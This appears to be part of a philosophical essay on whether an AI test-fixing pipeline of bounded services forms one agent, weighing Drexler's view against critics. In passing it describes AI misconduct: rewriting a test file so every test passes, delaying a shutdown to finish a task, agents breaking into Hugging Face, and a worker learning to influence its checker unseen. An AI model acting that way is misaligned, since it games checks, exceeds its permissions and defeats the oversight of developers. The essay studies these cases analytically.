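The goal of passing the tests might belong to the language model, to the whole pipeline or to the people who wrote the task. To investigate, the developer can run each of three models on the same three tasks: repairing the login tests, making the login page load faster and translating its messages into French. If the outcome matches the assigned task whichever model she uses, the goal isn't a fixed property of any model's weights.

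Existing results suggest it mostly would. Most models in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation followed the system prompt, but Qwen3-235B kept its old goal after the prompt changed, and GPT-OSS-20B made a detour for a useless key. The weights also contribute tendencies, which would appear in the developer's experiment as differences between models on the same task.

A worker may have no information about the goal. Its instructions might say only that a function should return dates as year, month and day, without mentioning logins or tests. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The mouse's goal depends partly on its surroundings, because the yellow thing there is cheese. Similarly, the worker's edit is a step towards passing the tests only because of the plan around it.

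Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracked progress through a task's structure. They conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. An orchestrator that records which steps are finished could work similarly, so searching inside one model for a representation of "working login" might find nothing even if the pipeline reliably produces working logins.

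The actor-critic programs that Kenton and colleagues analysed show how looking at only one part of a system can mislead. If the world starts to respond differently to the program's actions, the actor's policy changes only because the critic's does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised the case of a diagram that showed the critic as the only agent. Since the critic's goal is accurate prediction, the diagram wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. Someone who studied only the pipeline's checker, whose job is to report accurately, could make the same mistake.

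It is harder to separate the pipeline from the developer. As long as both aim to pass the tests, the causal procedure merges them into one agent. She can separate them by planting an error in one of the tests, so that it expects the date 31 April. She wants a working login, so she would correct the test. A pipeline that alters the code until it produces 31 April is pursuing passing tests, while one that reports the faulty test is pursuing something closer to her purpose.

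It is therefore best to assign the goal of passing the tests to the whole pipeline, for as long as the run lasts. The developer supplies the purpose that the tests stand for, and the models add tendencies from their training. This division also helps diagnose problems. A problem that appears with every model probably comes from the task or the program, while one that appears with only one model probably comes from that model's training.

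### Can bounded services form one agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues against treating such a whole as an agent. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or checking a design. He disputes a common assumption that any system made of rational agents will itself act as one powerful agent.

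The assumption is appealing partly because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising some utility function. Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since a single choice can't conflict with another. A translation service could therefore be rational in this sense, and use vast knowledge, without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given.

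He adds that the goals of separate services need not merge. The services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, which benefits their client. A fixed function "cannot negotiate" or adjust to another service's purpose. A client can also consult one service without going through another, which she couldn't do if they were a single entity.

Drexler illustrates this with a system for engineering design. One part talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into specifications, and the core repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs, storing the results in a library. No part has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. In 2025, AlphaEvolve used much the same core, with people writing the scoring function, and beat some of the best known results in mathematics. That is good evidence that a loop of bounded steps can do excellent work without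 any part pursuing a larger aim.

The test-fixing pipeline has a similar structure, and critics can reply that the loop has abilities its parts lack. The worker makes edits but needs the checker to tell whether they helped, and the checker can't make edits itself. The orchestrator connects them so that the whole works towards an end neither could reach alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its score on software problems without any change to its language model.

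Language models also weaken the point about fixed functions. Drexler's example is a translator that takes in one string of text and returns another. A frozen language model does the same, but it can take in another model's offer and return a counter-offer. Disagreements between parts also don't prevent the whole from acting as a single agent. The citizens in the simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues disagreed, yet a country that followed its median voter was easy to predict as one agent.

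Drexler had already conceded much of this. He wrote that combinations of services could implement complex agents, that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. His main claim is that this doesn't happen automatically. He denies that the combination must maximise some broad utility function, but the critics need only show that it adapts towards an end. The ablations support the critics on that narrower point, while the pipeline's twelve tests and limited budget fit his picture of a bounded task.

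He also has a good reply to the worry that such systems will seek to preserve themselves or gain resources. Useful services tend to stay in use and earn money, but he calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's turning towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. The causal test can help distinguish the two. The developer tells the pipeline that a scheduled shutdown will end its run before the tests pass. If it rearranges its work to finish sooner, it is still doing its task. If it tries to delay the shutdown, staying in operation has become one of its means of completing the task. If the notice makes no difference, the run gives no evidence of more than a tropism.

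Limiting an agent's task doesn't guarantee limits on how the agent does it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, which was a limited task. This is weaker evidence about services, because those agents could already plan and act for themselves, whereas Drexler was writing about parts that can't. Drexler suggests subtracting points for resource use and side effects, so that stronger optimisation makes a system safer. Suppose a run gets 100 points if all the tests pass and loses one for each file it changes. A careful repair that changes two files scores 98, and a careless one that changes 30 scores 70, so a better optimiser avoids the careless repair. But rewriting the test file so that every test passes changes only one file and scores 99, because the penalty works only against side effects that someone has thought to include.

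The causal procedure would also miss some connections between services. Suppose a checking service decides how closely to inspect a worker's edit before the edit arrives, based on how often that worker made mistakes in past jobs. The present edit can't affect its own inspection, but the worker's habits affect later ones. Kenton and colleagues show that in a case with this structure, their procedure identifies the second party as an agent but misses the first. A worker could therefore learn to influence its checker while the procedure found only one agent.

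Drexler's most practical point is that the client can consult each service separately, but this depends on how the developer builds the pipeline. A client who can read the checker's results directly can compare them with the orchestrator's report. If she sees only the orchestrator's summary, she is in practice dealing with a single entity, even if the pipeline contains many services.
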